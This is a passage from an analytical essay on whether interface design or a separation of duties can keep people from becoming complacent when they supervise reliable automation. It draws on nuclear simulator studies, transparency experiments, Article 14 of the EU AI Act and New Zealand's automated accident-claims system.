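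Explanations can make people less attentive. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a coherent explanation may give people false confidence in a flawed system. It cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation. Explanations of a system's routine decisions may also reveal little about the unusual cases it cannot handle well, where supervision matters most.

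Showing the system's confidence is a simpler form of transparency. Norman complained about alarms with a single threshold and cited a 1988 paper by Robert Sorkin and two colleagues on likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable a fault is. An invented example shows why these might help. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 checks involve a real fault, and that a single-threshold alarm sounds for 95 of these and for 2% of the checks without a fault. It will sound about 2,100 times, and only 95 of those alarms, or 4.5%, will be real, so people who ignore it are being fairly reasonable.

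A designer could split the same alarms into strong and weak warnings. If 70 of the faults and 100 of the false alarms produce strong warnings, about 41% of the strong warnings indicate real faults, compared with 1.3% of the weak ones. The sensors are no better, but the operator knows which warnings deserve an immediate response, which addresses both trust and attention.

Displaying a system's confidence helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. The EDPS recommends confidence scores but notes that automated systems often cannot detect the limits of their own abilities. If a system reports high confidence in a wrong output, the score will falsely reassure the operator. A graded alarm also does not help with a fault that triggers no alarm, unless the operator has some other reason to check.

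### Reminders and deliberate friction

The remaining mechanisms are meant to change what the operator does. Awareness checkpoints, as the EDPS calls them, are short tasks that interrupt monitoring and make the operator think about the state of the system. The operator might have to answer a question about a hypothetical situation or respond to a simulated anomaly.

Threat Image Projection, used in X-ray screening, is the clearest example. The software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. A screener who looks at 1,000 bags a day might never see a real bomb, but if one image in 200 contains a fictional threat, there will be about five a day to find. This gives the screener a reason to keep looking, much as automation of varying reliability seems to have done for participants in the 1993 complacency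 experiments.

Planting threats also measures how many failures people catch, and most workplaces lack such a measurement. It covers only the kinds of threat that somebody thought to plant, and screeners may learn to recognise the fakes. The EDPS says the unpredictability "prevents complacency", but the mechanism alone cannot justify a claim that strong.

The method works badly in some other jobs. A screener who stops a harmless bag wastes only a minute, whereas a control room operator shown a fictional leak might close a real valve before learning that it was a test. Simulating faults away from the live controls is safer, but operators then know to expect them.

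Deliberate friction makes it harder to accept the machine's answer immediately. For example, an interface can require people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A radiologist might mark suspicious areas on a scan before revealing the AI's marks. The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether this order works better than showing the output first. It also recommends asking for a prior decision in training, where time allows, because this makes automation bias easier to detect.

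This is the only one of these designs that addresses skill directly, because people practise making the judgement every time. It also forces them to look at the evidence, and the machine cannot influence a judgement they have already recorded. They may still abandon a correct answer afterwards, but they will know that the machine's answer was different.

Requiring operators to record a judgement before the machine acts makes them do work the machine was supposed to save them. They also can't do this before each of a controller's hundreds of small valve movements. They may start entering "normal" every time, like Bainbridge's operators, who filled in logs without noticing the numbers. And if the machine is there because it judges better than people do, there will be many disagreements in which the person is wrong. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the person or the machine, which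 is the problem Bainbridge raised.

A second reviewer also adds friction. The EDPS distinguishes between one person checking another's decision and two people deciding separately, without knowing each other's answer. Separate decisions protect better against automation bias, but only if both people decide before seeing the machine's recommendation.

### Why a better display might not be enough

Someone catches a failure on a display only if they look in time and then recognise what they see:

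share caught = chance of looking in time × chance of noticing after looking

Most interface improvements raise the chance that operators notice a failure when they look. Suppose operators look in time for half of all failures and notice 60% of those, so they catch 30%. A better display that lets them notice 90% should raise the share caught to 45%. But a clear, professional display may also make the machine seem more trustworthy, so operators look less often. If they now look in time for only 30% of failures, they catch 27%, slightly fewer than before. In this invented example, the new display does harm if the chance of looking in time falls below one third.

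A display can be designed to attract operators' attention so that they don't have to decide to look, but a second automated system then has to decide when to attract it. Operators will stop watching that system too if it rarely fails, as Bainbridge warned about alarms. If the second system could recognise every situation the first cannot handle, it could often put the process into a safe state without waiting for a person.

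Displays may still work. A second machine may catch many of the first one's errors, even if neither catches everything. People can also receive feedback without deliberately checking for it. Norman describes a paper mill where operators used to walk the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process, before the company moved them into a soundproof glass control room. Someone busy with another task would hear a malfunctioning pump but not notice a number on a screen. Vicente and Rasmussen confined their 1990 paper to visual displays and left the other senses to future research.

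### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The design approach is now part of European law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people in charge must be able, as appropriate, to:

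- understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard or reverse the output,
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is close to a legal version of observability and directability, except that it also covers awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only this one.

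Requiring awareness is a weak safeguard because training and instructions seem to do little against automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where managers set the workload and deadlines. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight but has no matching duty to make them aware of the bias. Automation bias is also hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision would have been. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly notes that there is no clear standard for when an overseer has recognised the bias or when oversight is effective.

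Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive areas, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 14 will never apply directly to some of those products. In civil aviation, the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Aviation law would therefore govern an AI autopilot, and its requirements may or may not match those of Article 14. The amending regulation also removed machinery from Article 14's direct application, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

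The EDPS paper is more sceptical about oversight than Article 14, though it offers no legal interpretation. It rejects the assumptions that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations and that a human supervisor can make up for a defective system. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions. In a follow-up checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

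The paper also identifies an obstacle that no display can remove. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they were overworked and had little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under those conditions, an adviser could have noticed an error, understood it and known what to do, but still not corrected it.

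For this reason the EDPS wants external audits of how people use these systems, including how often they simply agree with the output. One audit found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because officers should agree with a system that is usually right. An auditor would also need to know what officers did when the algorithm was wrong.

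## Has interface design eliminated complacency where it has been tested?

As in the Spanish police case, how often people agree with a machine is weak evidence of how well they check it. A fair test of whether a display prevents complacency needs automation that is nearly always right, a rare unannounced failure, a count of how many people catch it, and a comparison group using an ordinary display.

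None of the tests in the table below does all of this, partly because it would require many participants, and licensed reactor operators are scarce. A person who meets only one failure supplies only one result. Staging more failures per person produces more data, but it also teaches participants to expect failures.

| Test | What it gets right | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic advice, with or without a side view of the traffic | A run of correct advice, then a first failure | Measured how well people resolved the conflict, not how often they checked |
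| Displays of automatic devices in a nuclear simulator | Licensed operators and malfunctioning automation | Malfunctions came far more often than in a real plant |
| Ecological displays in a nuclear simulator | Licensed operators and a score for noticing trouble before any alarm | The plant failed, not the automation, and something went wrong in every run |
| Advice on choosing uncrewed vehicles | A count of how much wrong advice people accepted | In one large experiment, a quarter of the advice was wrong |
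| Tutors overseeing an AI assistant | Three months of real work | No count of the errors they caught |

The air traffic experiment that Wickens described comes closest, but a run of good advice in one session gives people much less reason to stop checking than years of good advice would.

### Nuclear crews and their automatic devices

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. Two of them involved small automatic devices spread throughout the plant, including controllers, which hold a quantity such as pressure steady, and interlocks, which block an action when it would be dangerous. Making the devices' activity visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the other experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays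 showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear.

The two successful experiments are probably those that Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) described in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*. Those experiments, run at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, tested how operators handled two types of automation malfunction. One interface described the automation's activity in words and graphics, while the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it showed that the display needed specific changes. The second found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, the 2019 paper presents the first more favourably than the 2002 paper did, which is a reason to give the second more weight.

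Several explanations are plausible for why the benefit did not carry over to automation that executes procedures, but the experiments differed in too many ways to choose between them. The location of the information may have mattered, because an operator who looks at a valve will see a note beside it that an interlock is holding it shut, but must look separately at a display about the automation. The amount of reading may also have mattered, because a controller's activity can be described in a few words, whereas a procedure has many steps, each with conditions attached.

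Operators may also have had little to gain from the displays because they were already following the process. The experiment was probably one from 2009 that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) discuss in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In it, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators who had never worked with such a system stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They found 17 probable cases, had specialists examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

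These results are encouraging for the feedwater controller, which is a single device whose valve position would fit naturally on a display beside the water level. The software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX was also a fairly narrow automatic function. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points to emails between the system's developers and the regulator showing that it was deliberately hidden. Showing pilots what the software was doing would have been the kind of transparency with the better record. There is much less reason to expect the same benefit from a panel explaining what an AI agent is doing during a long procedure.

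### Noticing trouble before the alarm

One especially relevant experiment tested ecological displays, which draw the physical relationships between measurements. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) put six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor in a simulator of the same plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the results concern only the turbine operators because the new displays covered only their side of the plant.

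The turbine operators used three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels on a screen, the advanced set added some graphics and small trend charts, and the third set was ecological. After about seven hours of training, each crew went through six scenarios, three of which involved faults that plant procedures didn't cover. In each scenario, the first alarm came after five to ten minutes, and the crew then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the problem. A process expert watched and awarded points for actions that experts had listed in advance.

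The ecological displays gave a marked advantage only before the alarm, and only for faults that the procedures did not cover. This pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores (p = 0.02). Average scores across all situations did not differ significantly between the three sets of displays.

The gain before the alarm is encouraging for the design-based approach, because that is when operators have only the display to rely on and when a complacent operator would do worst. But Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help most with unfamiliar problems, and the displays made no noticeable difference after the alarm. Because the gain appeared in only some of the conditions where the theory predicted it, another experiment is needed to confirm it.

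Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores for workload, which operators rated by answering questions that included ambiguous displays and missing information among their topics. A better display should improve those ratings directly, so adjusting for them can remove part of the display's real effect or create a difference that the raw scores do not contain. The expert who scored the crews also watched them work, and so presumably knew which displays they were using.

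Even if the advantage is real, it concerns noticing, not complacency. The operators were in a laboratory for three days, ran three scenarios on each of the last two, and met a fault in every scenario, so they had good reason to watch the screen.

Some evidence about checking comes from computerised procedures, which show operators whether each condition for the next step is met. Slides published by the NRC describe tests in which the computer sometimes got this wrong. Unlicensed operators at a training centre noticed when it showed that a condition was not met although it was, but they missed the opposite error. That error is easier to miss because the procedure moves on to the next step.

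In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, one crew "checked everything", as the plant's rules required and as they had been trained to do. One crew is very little evidence, and it differed from the others in experience as well as in its rules, but the result suggests that a working habit can keep people checking where a screen alone did not. A possible drawback, also raised in the slides, is that a crew that follows every step of the computer's work gives its shift supervisor more to do.

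### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

The largest recent body of experiments is about uncrewed vehicles. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to compare two vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and an automated aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one. For half of the missions, the display also showed how the aid had reached its recommendation and the outcome it predicted for each vehicle. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

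Greater accuracy sounds like less complacency, but it can arise in two ways, by accepting more of the correct advice or by rejecting more of the wrong advice:

accuracy = *r* × (share of correct advice accepted) + (1 − *r*) × (share of wrong advice rejected),

where *r* is the share of advice that is correct. Suppose the aid is right on 150 of 200 missions, and people reject 60% of its wrong advice. If a new display raises the share of correct advice they accept from 80% to 90%, they make 165 good decisions instead of 150. They still follow the aid into 20 mistakes, exactly as before. When the aid is right 999 times in 1,000, wrong advice has so little weight in the formula that people could stop catching errors altogether and accuracy would barely change.

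These figures are invented, but the pattern has appeared in experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier experiments from the same line of research, in which transparency helped people tell good advice from bad. Most of the gain came from accepting good advice, and people also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

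The most direct evidence on complacency comes from Gegoff and colleagues (2023), who told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when the aid's reliability was low. They rejected less of the wrong advice when its reliability was high, and transparency did not fix this. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants may not have examined the extra information closely when they expected the aid to be right, which is consistent with Bainbridge's point about screens.

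*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency reduced how much people checked the automation without making their decisions more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit because people also decided faster. That is fair if the display had already shown them what a check would have revealed. For a system that fails once in several years, however, less checking with no gain in accuracy is weak evidence for transparency. In the same experiment, higher stakes, unlike transparency, led people to check more and reject more wrong advice.

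Researchers have tried several ways to get more out of transparency:

- In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants choose how much information to see. They asked for more on 41% of missions, mainly those that seemed difficult, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.
- *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested a message that appeared when a participant's trust was out of line with the aid's performance. It told them to take their time and check the display carefully, and had no effect on accuracy.
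- *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* cut the time for each decision from 25 seconds to 12. Transparency still helped, but it did not make up for the lost time.

People who can choose when to see an explanation ask for one when a case looks hard, so they may miss a rare but dangerous error in a case that looks easy. Results on fixed transparency are also mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues found that it made decisions faster but not more accurate, although an analysis of all the group's experiments with this task showed better accuracy overall.

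Telling people how confident the automation is has also had mixed results. In the experiment with 131 students, about half were shown whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so the labels brought no overall gain. McGuirl and Sarter reported in 2006 that a similar display made pilots less prone to automation bias in decisions about ice on the aircraft, but many of the pilots simply disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low. Experiments with graded alarms have had better results, perhaps because an alarm only has to show people where to look.

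Explaining an aid beforehand can have a similar effect to explaining it on the screen. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants instructions that said which features of a situation a ship collision-avoidance aid took into account. These participants followed the aid more often and did better at the task. Both results are desirable when an aid is mostly correct, but automation bias would also make people follow it more often, and the two explanations can be distinguished only when the aid is wrong.

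### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of transparency reach conclusions that seem to conflict. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) examined 17 experiments and found an overall trend towards a benefit. It judged transparency promising for improving awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is also favourable, and later papers cite it for the view that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing people down.

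Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The description of Rajabiyazdi's 2023 talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, reports "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle" and contradictory results even in similar settings.

Part of the disagreement is about the question. A review can find that most experiments point towards a benefit while a meta-analysis finds the average too uncertain to tell from zero. This happens easily when the true effect differs from one display to the next. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but that the effects of individual displays vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten studies, the uncertainty in the average from this variation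 alone is

0.5 / √10 ≈ 0.16,

which gives a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.66. The benefit in this invented example is real, and most of the studies would probably show one, but the meta-analysis could not rule out zero.

In the same example, if the effects follow a normal distribution, about 27% of displays would make performance worse. Designers should therefore care about the variation as much as the average. Even after a favourable review, the particular display that a plant or an airline intends to install still needs testing.

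Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe examined experiments based on Chen and colleagues' three-level model of transparency (actions, reasons and predictions). They found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface, so "high transparency" meant different things in different experiments. Task performance did not always improve as the model predicts, and Skraaning and colleagues thought it premature to treat the model as validated.

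The reviews also combine studies of different jobs. Van de Merwe and colleagues noticed that results depended on the task, the type of automated agent, and how far designers had built the new information into existing displays. This last factor fits the nuclear experiments, where the successful displays dealt with individual devices and the unsuccessful one was separate.

*Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, a review of 14 empirical papers, also found mixed results. It describes a shift from showing as much as possible all the time to displays that adapt to the person's needs. Such displays might help a busy operator, but not during a failure that the automation has not detected.

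Experiments on transparency mostly measure how accurately people use advice that is often wrong. A meta-analysis can estimate that accuracy very well, but averaging more of these experiments would not settle whether transparency eliminates complacency, because they provide little evidence about an operator whose machine last failed three years ago.

### Eight tutors and a repetitive job

Laboratory sessions also don't show what happens when supervision becomes a weekly chore. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors found this repetitive, and most could not tell whether their comments made any difference.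 The lecturer had decided not to feed the comments back into the assistant straight away.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments.

Tutors liked the filter because it let them pick conversations that interested them, and they said sharing gave them a sense of community. Yet most rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so. Ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their task and its effects, rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other, but the tutors still did not know whether their interventions mattered.

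These ratings are only suggestive, because the study had eight people, about three weeks of the new interface and no comparison group. It also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the interface could have made the job more pleasant without making it more effective. The filter might even reduce safety, since a tutor who picks the most interesting conversations could easily skip a dull one in which the assistant teaches a student something false.

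Counting the mistakes would have been hard anyway, because the tutors had no agreed standard for what a mistake was. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that somebody in charge has to choose it. They similarly argue that no interface can make the tutors' comments matter if nobody acts on them.

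Supervisors who believe that catching an error changes nothing have little reason to look for one, which can make them complacent. Their belief may be correct. The remedy is to change the organisation or the division of work so that their intervention has some result. A better interface can then show them that result.

### Do reminders restore drivers' attention?

Partially automated cars steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In their meta-analysis *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that drivers are more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the system is on. Manufacturers try to counter this with reminders, which typically appear when the car detects no hands on the wheel or a camera detects the driver looking elsewhere.

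Reminders can only require actions that the car can detect, and a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. In March 2018 a Tesla using its Autopilot system steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The car measured his engagement by the force of his hands on the wheel. US investigators concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and listed the car's ineffective monitoring among the contributing factors.

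A camera is better, because looking at the road is closer to what the driver is meant to do. But a driver may learn to look up only when reminded. Suppose a reminder comes every 30 seconds, the driver answers it with a two-second glance, and a hazard has to be noticed within five seconds of appearing. The driver's glance falls within that time for only

(2 + 5) / 30 ≈ 23%

of hazards. Doubling the frequency of reminders raises this to 47%, and probably also makes drivers want to switch the system off. A driver who used to look up often without any prompting, and now waits for the reminder, could end up less safe than before.

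A quick response to a reminder does not show whether the reminder restored the driver's attention or only taught the driver to satisfy it. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow drivers for weeks, see whether their eyes stay on the road after the reminder stops, and include some hazards that the automation misses. The crash at Mountain View shows that a reminder based on the steering wheel can fail to keep a driver engaged. It does not show how often reminders work, because no one investigates when a driver looks up in time to avoid a crash.

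The message telling people to check the uncrewed vehicle display carefully did not make their decisions more accurate, which is discouraging for other direct reminders to pay attention. Planting fictional threats in X-ray images is more promising, because a screener can pass the test only by finding the threat. The same method would not be safe in a car, where it would mean showing the driver a fictional pedestrian.

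### Elimination and reduction

Nobody in these studies showed that an interface eliminated complacency, and most of the studies could not have shown it. Suppose a display worked so well that all six crews in a simulator caught a failure, with one failure each. The true chance of missing it could still be as high as 39%, because six crews in a row would all succeed 5% of the time at that rate. In general, if *n* independent crews all catch the failure, the upper 95% limit on the chance of a miss is

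1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

To bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate below 1%, researchers would need to test 299 crews without a single miss. Even that result would show only that crews catch failures in a simulator, where they expect something to happen.

There is also some direct evidence against the claim that interface design eliminates complacency. Gegoff and colleagues found complacency with a reliable aid and a display that explained its advice, as Bainbridge would have expected. In at least one other experiment, transparency made people check less. The tasks were short, so these experiments do not prove that every interface must fail, but they do show that good information is not enough. Anyone who claims that a particular interface eliminates complacency should have to produce the missing test of that claim.

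Decent evidence supports the weaker claim that design can reduce the harm. Displays of individual automatic devices appeared to help nuclear crews, and ecological displays probably helped them notice unfamiliar faults before an alarm. A side view of the traffic helped people recover from bad advice. Transparency also tends to improve how people use advice about uncrewed vehicles. The effects look weakest for automation that carries out whole procedures, and they vary enough that designers should test each display.

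Few of the experiments measured how often people check a reliable machine, so whether design reduces complacency itself by getting them to check more often is less certain than supporters or critics tend to suggest. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) described plans for simulator experiments in which the automation masks a fault or pursues its goal without detecting one, and for tests of ways to help operators cope. These scenarios resemble the leaking feedwater pipe much more closely than the other experiments do.

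## Can a cleaner separation of duties avoid complacency?

If no display reliably keeps people checking a machine that hardly ever fails, designers could arrange the work so that nobody has to check it. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues proposed this in 2019. They were writing about algorithms that help officials make decisions, such as whether to grant parole, but they drew on research about pilots and plant operators. In their view, people who supervise a mostly reliable machine will become complacent, and designers can only work around that tendency because nothing removes it directly.

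### Three ways around complacency

Zerilli and colleagues give designers three options:

- use a less reliable tool, which people will not trust enough to stop checking,
- automate only part of the task,
- wait until the machine is better than a person.

Choosing a less reliable tool makes sense only if the tool adds something people lack. Software that predicts reoffending draws on far more cases than any judge could remember, so it may be useful even if it is often wrong. The judge and the software then work on the same question, and the judge still has to think about it. Zerilli and colleagues urge great caution because such tools improve. Judges who were right to doubt the software may gradually come to rely on it without anyone deciding that they should.

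Automating only part of a task does not by itself prevent complacency. People in the complacency experiments missed failures when they had other work to do, so giving a supervisor more duties could make the problem worse. Zerilli and colleagues therefore prefer to combine partial automation with high reliability. They would split a decision into parts and give the machine only those it does significantly better than people. At a border, for example, a gate could check passports while officers handled everything else, without rechecking the passports.

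Zerilli and colleagues want the separation to be strict. People should not interfere with the machine's outputs, because people tend to introduce errors, and they often do not need to know what the outputs are. Where it helps, the allocation should also be dynamic, so that a person and a machine can hand a task back and forth, as when a driver switches off cruise control.

A system can be better than human without being near perfect, though Zerilli and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. One of their examples is software that predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts. Someone who followed the software blindly would do better than the experts but would still be wrong a quarter of the time. Someone who could spot even a few of its mistakes would do better still. Whether complacency matters therefore depends on how well people could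 catch the machine's errors, not on how well they would do the task without it.

### A system that cannot decline a claim

The main example is from New Zealand, which has compensated people for accidental injuries since 1974, whoever was at fault. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to process every claim by hand. Zerilli and colleagues describe a new system, then about to start, in which each claim passes through three checkpoints:

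1. Has the claimant supplied the essential information, such as the date of the accident and the type of injury?
2. Can the software match the description to a known kind of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury?
3. Do two statistical models indicate that ACC should cover the claim?

A claim that fails at any checkpoint goes to a member of staff. The system can accept a claim or refer it, but it cannot decline one.

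A technical summary by ACC (2018) describes the last checkpoint. One model estimates the probability that ACC would accept the claim, mainly from the diagnosis. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system accepts the claim. If it falls just short, a second model scores the claim's complexity, and the system accepts the claim if it is simple and cheap. Claims that fall well short go to staff, as do claims with very rare diagnoses, which have too few past cases for a reliable estimate. The summary differs from Zerilli and colleagues on the second checkpoint. According to ACC, the accident categories are for statistics and play no part in approval, although certain words in the description lower a claim's score.

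Zerilli and colleagues admire the rule that only a person can decline a claim, because it turns a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. If the system wrongly accepts a claim, ACC loses some money, and if it wrongly refers one, the claimant loses some time. This rule probably contributes as much to safety as the separation of duties does. An automatic reactor shutdown has a similar advantage, since an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but usually safe. But many functions have no harmless error. For example, software that pushes an aircraft's nose down can cause a crash by acting when it should not, and perhaps also by failing to act when it should.

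### What happened to the claims system

The system went live in September 2018. ACC (2022) released internal reviews from the next two years in response to an information request. In its first year the system processed 1.18 million claims from filing to acceptance, and the share of claims approved within an hour rose from less than 20% to 65%. Each week staff checked about 650 claims that the system had judged acceptable. After 37,000 checks they had found seven that ACC should have declined, or about 0.02%. ACC declines roughly 4% of all claims, so this figure is low not only because most claims are valid.

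ACC also moved the boundary between the machine's work and the staff's. It first aimed to accept 70% of ordinary claims automatically, but the remaining claims put its assessment team under considerable pressure, and by early 2019 it had raised the target to 90%. It raised the target to 95% during the Covid-19 lockdown in 2020 because of concerns about staffing. The low error rate made these changes reasonable. Zerilli and colleagues describe the boundary as the point where the algorithm reaches the limit of its competence, but at ACC the staff's workload helped set it.

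According to ACC's *How we assess claims*, the system still does not decline claims. But ACC now has a separate AI tool without this protection. Bradley (2026) reports in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* that it uses a large language model to read the records of people receiving weekly payments for minor injuries, such as sprains, and flags claims that ACC might be able to suspend. Staff review each flagged claim and decide. An early version flagged roughly 80% of claims, many of them wrongly, and ACC adjusted it. In the trial, clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of cases with the tool, compared with about 15% when staff chose the cases by hand. ACC listed over-reliance by staff as a risk.

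Here, too, the machine sorts claims and people make the difficult decisions. But an injured person may lose their income if a reviewer goes along with this tool too easily. Walton (2026), in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, quotes an ACC executive as saying that half of about 2,100 flagged claims led to no change. The others led to increased, modified or suspended support, and he could not say how many were suspensions. Staff evidently do not follow the tool every time, but the figures do not show whether they suspended the right claims.

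Press coverage has linked the tool to a rise in suspension letters, from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. The tool cannot account for much of that rise, because even if every flagged claim had produced a letter, those letters would make up only about 3% of the 2026 total. ACC says it now also sends suspension letters when a medical certificate expires.

### Who notices when the machine's share fails?

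Someone who ignores the machine's share of the work will not notice when the machine fails. Zerilli and colleagues accept this because they would give the machine only tasks it does so reliably that complacency is practically harmless. This can be the better choice. In the earlier calculation, a reliable machine that nobody watched had fewer uncaught failures than a less reliable one that people watched fairly well.

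But it fits badly with another of their views. They consider a system to be under meaningful human control only if its operators can correct or stop it in time to prevent the worst effects, and they assume that such control is always desirable. Operators who cannot see the machine's outputs, and are not allowed to interfere with them, lack that control over the machine's share of the work.

ACC looks for failures afterwards, through its weekly audit. This works for claims because a wrong acceptance does little harm and ACC can reconsider it later. A later audit would not help the crew of an aircraft whose autopilot was failing.

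The audit also brings back the kind of job that the separation was supposed to remove. The auditors check 650 claims a week and have found one error in about every 5,300, so they find a wrong acceptance roughly once every eight weeks. People are bad at spotting errors this rare, so the auditors have probably missed some. If they caught only 30% of the errors, the true number in those 37,000 claims would be about 23, not seven. That would still be a low rate for claims, but underestimating a safety system's failure rate by a factor of three could be serious.

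Rare failures are as hard to rule out by testing machines as by testing crews. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million successes in a row, which would take almost 90 years at ACC's rate of checking. The test conditions would also have to resemble those of actual use.

Zerilli and colleagues suggest that splitting a decision into smaller parts makes it easier to find a good enough machine for each one. That is plausible, but small failure rates add up. Suppose a decision has ten parts, each handled by a separate machine that is right 99.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one part will go wrong in about 1% of decisions.

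### Parts that depend on each other

In most of the wrongly accepted claims that ACC found, the accident described was not enough to cause the injury. The approval model adds up separate scores for the diagnosis, certain key words and other factors, so it cannot detect when an accident and an injury, each ordinary on its own, do not belong together. A person reading a claim that a paper cut had broken someone's wrist would see the problem at once.

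ACC's designers did anticipate some interactions. If a claim lists both an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning, a rule sends the whole claim to staff because of the poisoning, even though the sprain would probably qualify by itself.

Other interactions were outside the decision. The software that sorted accidents into categories had no role in approving claims, but ACC used its categories to calculate whether injury-prevention programmes were worth the money, and the automatic coding distorted the results. One model treated "bit" as a form of "bite", so it flagged people hit by a bit of something as possible victims of animals. ACC changed 31 of its 229 categorising models in 2019. Staff had also coded accidents inconsistently before automation, so the software was not wholly to blame.

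Zerilli and colleagues call for a clear division of labour that suits its context, but they offer no method for finding out what else depends on a part of the work before people stop paying attention to it. Without such a method, their proposal risks relying on the substitution assumption, that a machine can take over one part of the work without changing the rest.

### Handing tasks back and forth

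Dynamic allocation seems to contradict strict separation. A pilot who takes over altitude control needs to know what the autopilot was doing, but won't if they have been ignoring it. Zerilli and colleagues would allow handovers only for tasks that the person and the machine do about equally well, and they expect designers to weigh their principles differently in each case. The claims system, for instance, has no handovers, and they think adding some would not improve it.

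This resolves the contradiction for a whole system, but not for a single task. Strict separation requires a machine that is much better than a person, while safe handovers require one that is at most slightly better. Designers therefore have to choose one or the other for each task, and complacency is still a danger where they choose handovers.

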